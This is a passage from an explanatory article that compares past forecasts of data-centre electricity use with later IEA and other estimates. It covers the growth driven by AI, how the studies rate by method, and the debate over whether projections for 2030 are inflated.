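Data centres' electricity use has grown quickly since Andrae revised his forecast. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and their use had grown by 12% a year over the previous five years. The agency's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 485 TWh for 2025, 17% more than in 2024.

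The IEA's figures are still estimates that rely heavily on server shipment data, and the agency acknowledges substantial uncertainty even about present consumption. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, a review for IEA 4E, started instead from what companies report. They estimated that the data centres of 60 large operators used around 200 TWh in 2023. Assuming that these operators ran 70–90% of hyperscale and rented capacity, they estimated that all such capacity used 220–285 TWh. They then added 71 TWh for data centres that companies run for themselves and 10–20 TWh for the rest, for a total of 300–380 TWh, excluding cryptocurrency mining. The 71 TWh is a 2018 figure from Masanet's group, which Kamiya and Coroamă assumed had not changed, so their total is not a fully independent check on estimates based on equipment counts.

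### How the forecasts did

The later estimates in this table come from the IEA for 2022 and 2025, and from Kamiya and Coroamă for 2023.

| Forecast for data centres | Year | Forecast, TWh | Later estimate, TWh | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrae and Edler 2015, all cases | 2022 | 400–1,700 | 240–340 | At least 18% too high |
| Andrae 2017 | 2025 | 1,200–3,000 | 485 | 2.5 to 6 times too high |
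| Masanet's group 2020 | 2023 | 210 | 300–380 | 30–45% too low |
| Andrae 2020, expected case | 2023 | 375 | 300–380 | Within the range |
| Andrae 2020, expected case | 2025 | 412 | 485 | 15% too low |
| Andrae 2020, best case | 2025 | 204 | 485 | 58% too low |

The 2017 forecast that ICT could use 20% of the world's electricity by 2025 was far too high. Efficiency did improve, so the condition about efficiency in Climate Home News accounts for part of the error. But the world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so ICT would have had to use 5,720 TWh to reach 20%. Data centres used 485 TWh, and devices, networks and manufacturing would have had to use more than ten times that to make up the rest.

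Masanet's group made the opposite error and projected too little growth. Its nearly flat projection may have held for a year or two after 2018, since Kamiya and Coroamă list IEA estimates of 200–250 TWh for 2020 and 220–320 TWh for 2021. By 2023 the projection was clearly too low, though this does not refute the group's more limited claim about the next doubling of computing demand.

AI explains only part of the projection's shortfall. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that AI used 30–50 TWh in 2023, but their overall estimate exceeds the projection by 90–170 TWh. Either other computing had also started to use much more electricity, or the group's count had been too low from the start, as Hintemann's work suggested.

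Andrae's expected case did much better, though partly because two errors offset each other. If growth was even, the IEA's rate of 12% a year implies about 264 TWh in 2020, followed by growth of 13% a year to reach 485 TWh in 2025. Andrae started higher, at 299 TWh, and expected slower growth of less than 7% a year. He was still closer than some other forecasts for 2025 made at about the same time. In 2021, Koot and Wijnhoven at the University of Twente, who took their starting assumptions from Masanet's group, projected 260–360 TWh for 2025. In 2019, the Shift Project had used the 2015 model to project 760–2,040 TWh.

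### Projections for 2030

Several organisations have made new projections for 2030 since the AI boom began. Goldman Sachs considered both demand for computing and supply of servers, giving more weight to supply. SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, combined satellite images of construction sites with data on chip shipments and limits on power supply. In *Total Energy Model 4.0*, Wu and Brocklehurst (2025) describe the result of their unconstrained model for IEA 4E as a hypothetical case in "a fictional world" and warn readers not to take it as a prediction.

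| Projection for data centres in 2030 | Published | Central figure, TWh | Other cases, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrae | 2020 | 974 | 366 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2024 | 1,150 | 820–1,400 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2024 | 1,500 | 500–2,250 |
| IEA | 2024 | 515 | 405–685 |
| IEA | April 2025 | 945 | |
| Wu and Brocklehurst | May 2025 | 2,510, without supply limits | |
| IEA, update | 2026 | 950 | |
| IEA, *World Energy Outlook* | November 2026 | about 1,000 | |

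The latest figure comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). In *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, Kitson (2026) reports the same total and attributes the rise in emissions mainly to AI's energy needs.

Some of the ranges are uncertain because researchers had to read values from published charts. Kamiya and Coroamă give 725–2,100 TWh for SemiAnalysis, while Wu and Brocklehurst give 500–2,250 TWh.

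The IEA nearly doubled its projection for 2030 between its 2024 outlook and April 2025. Andrae's unchanged figure was almost 90% above the 2024 projection but differed from the 2025 one by only about 3%. Actual use in 2025 was already close to the 515 TWh that the IEA had expected for 2030.

The present agreement could also disappear if companies adopt AI more slowly and local bottlenecks delay construction, as in the IEA's "Headwinds" case. Consumption in that case levels off at around 700 TWh after 2030, which would make Andrae's forecast of 974 TWh about 40% too high.

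### Whether the match supports Andrae's method

Wu and Brocklehurst point out that Andrae's estimates "do not explicitly account for AI", so it is fairer to compare them with the electricity that data centres use for everything else. Kamiya and Coroamă expect AI to use 200–400 TWh in 2030. Subtracting that from the IEA's 950 TWh leaves 550–750 TWh for other work. Andrae's figure is at least 30% higher than that, and 50% higher than Goldman Sachs's figure of 650 TWh for non-AI use. In the IEA 4E model, non-AI use is only 354 TWh.

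Andrae's forecast for 2025 was closer. Kamiya and Coroamă cite two estimates of AI's consumption that year: 100 TWh from the equipment maker Schneider Electric and about 200 TWh from SemiAnalysis. Non-AI work would then have used 285–385 TWh, compared with the 412 TWh Andrae forecast. Most of the overshoot comes after 2025, when growth in his expected case speeds up.

A forecast can get total electricity use right while being wrong about what uses it. For example, one forecaster might expect 950 TWh from ordinary computing and none from AI, while another expects 650 TWh from ordinary computing and 300 TWh from AI. Their totals match, but they would disagree about which equipment to regulate and where to look for the first signs of a slowdown.

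Accelerated servers, which are built around graphics processors or similar chips and used mainly for AI, account for almost half of the increase in data centre electricity use that the IEA expected between 2024 and 2030. Conventional servers account for about 20%. The rest comes from cooling, storage, network equipment and other overheads, which serve both kinds of server. If these overheads are divided in proportion to the growth of each kind, accelerated servers account for about 70% of the increase.

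Andrae had also expected electricity use to rise because efficiency gains would slow down. AI has followed a different pattern. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year recently, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. For both to be true, the amount of work, measured in tasks of constant difficulty, must have grown about fifteenfold:

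15 times the work × 0.1 times the energy per unit of work = 1.5 times the electricity

This illustration is rough, because these data centres also train models and the IEA's efficiency figure is for individual tasks, but it shows how consumption can surge while efficiency improves faster than ever. The IEA reports that the number of active users at major AI companies tripled in a year, and that generating video or running an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

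Ordinary chatbot answers need little electricity by comparison. The IEA calculates that if AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centre consumption. Chatbot answers would also add little to a forecast based on users' traffic, because they are mostly text.

In Andrae's defence, a proxy can work without identifying every cause, as long as it rises and falls with what it stands for. His 2015 indicator included traffic inside data centres, so in principle a traffic model could capture some of the data that AI servers handle internally. But without measurements of that data, the match in totals cannot show that the proxy worked. Andrae himself had suggested counting operations instead of traffic, which fits the growth of AI much better than the method behind the 974 TWh does.

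The 2025 result is weak evidence for Andrae's revised 2030 forecast. In a separate 2019 paper, he projected 429 TWh for 2025, slightly closer to the outcome than the 412 TWh in his 2020 revision, but 1,929 TWh for 2030, about twice the revised figure.

### Which methods deserve trust

Kamiya and Coroamă reviewed more than 100 publications and graded them by method, data and assumptions. They found the studies too varied for fixed criteria, so each graded every study separately before agreeing on a rating with the other. They rated the 2015 forecast "low" and the 2020 revision "low-medium", because Andrae had updated his assumptions but kept the same approach. They rated the count by Masanet's group "high".

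The studies they rated low in quality averaged 1,013 TWh for 2023, and those they rated high averaged 335 TWh. An author's employer was a poor guide to quality. Huawei, a university and a think tank had all produced poor studies, while some of the best came from telecoms companies. Peer review did not guarantee quality either, as they rated five of the nine peer-reviewed global estimates low or low-medium.

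Yet Andrae's expected figure for 2023 lies within their own range of 300–380 TWh, and the projection by the highly rated Masanet group lies well below it. The ratings mainly reflect how well a study establishes how much electricity data centres use, and a good count for 2018 does not guarantee a good forecast for 2023. Chance also plays a part, because forecasts and estimates for 2023 that relied on extrapolation ranged from under 200 to around 2,000 TWh, and with so wide a spread some will be close to the outcome whatever their method. Andrae's best case for 2023, 200 TWh, was even further off than the projection from Masanet's group.

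Kamiya and Coroamă advise modellers to base forecasts on equipment, check them against company data and avoid projecting more than five years ahead. Their list of poor practices, which draws on work by Koomey and Masanet, includes combining past energy intensity with projected demand, as the 2015 forecast did.

Kamiya and Coroamă also recommend checking forecasts against the investment they would require. Running AI chips on 100 TWh a year takes an average of 11.4 gigawatts, or 11.4 million chips that draw 1,000 watts each. At $30,000 per chip, the chips alone cost over $340 billion. They considered 700–900 TWh for AI in 2030 unrealistic because it would require more than $2 trillion of AI hardware. They thought global investment of about $1 trillion, enough for 300 TWh, was more plausible.

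Spending has since risen faster than they allowed for. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the capital expenditure of five technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and was set to rise by another 75% in 2026, which would bring the two-year total to more than $1.1 trillion. Much of this pays for buildings and other equipment, so it does not prove the higher forecasts right, but cost is now a weaker reason to reject them.

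### The dispute over AI power forecasts

Sceptics see a familiar pattern of overestimating electricity demand. In 1999 an article in *Forbes* predicted that half of the American grid would power the digital economy within a decade. By 2008, according to Kamiya and Coroamă, data centres were using almost 2% of the country's electricity. Koomey and his colleagues wrote a 2004 study to counter the *Forbes* claim, but even their estimate of the internet's electricity intensity, 136 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, later proved far too high.

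Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, draws on the same precedent in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025). He recalls that investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants after the earlier scare, and warns that an "electricity bubble" could now waste hundreds of billions of dollars. He expects data centres to account for only 5–10% of the growth in the world's electricity use up to 2030. The figures for 2025 are consistent with this forecast, as data centres added 70 TWh, roughly 8% of the total growth of about 830 TWh. In response to reports of "explosive" growth, the Bipartisan Policy Center points out in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) that electrification also adds to demand.

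Recent forecasts have changed enough to justify some of this caution. Kamiya and Coroamă found that Boston Consulting Group raised its projection of American data centres' electricity use in 2030 from 335–390 TWh in September 2023 to 800–1,050 TWh nine months later. McKinsey's projection of the data centres' capacity more than doubled in 20 months.

But the present boom differs from the earlier scares because consumption really is rising. Kamiya and Coroamă, who sharply criticize past exaggeration, conclude that efficiency gains largely offset the growth in demand up to 2018 but no longer do. The four largest operators, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, more than tripled their electricity use between 2018 and 2023. Shehabi and colleagues, whose count of American equipment Kamiya and Coroamă consider highly credible, project 325–580 TWh for the United States alone in 2028,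 up from 178 TWh in 2023.

In its 2026 update, the IEA argued that shortages of chips, memory and grid connections make the highest near-term forecasts less likely, but that consumption could exceed its own projections after 2030. It had earlier estimated that 20% of planned data centres could face delays connecting to the grid, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030*.

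Lovins's strongest argument is that individual power companies can lose heavily even if the global forecasts are right. By February 2025, the operator of the Texas grid had received requests to connect 99 gigawatts of new demand, including 41 gigawatts for data centres, although the highest demand it had ever served was 85.5 gigawatts. If a power company builds plants and lines for a data centre that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for them. Lovins wants regulators to make developers guarantee their power payments with bonds or insurance, so that the price of the guarantee reflects their risk of default.
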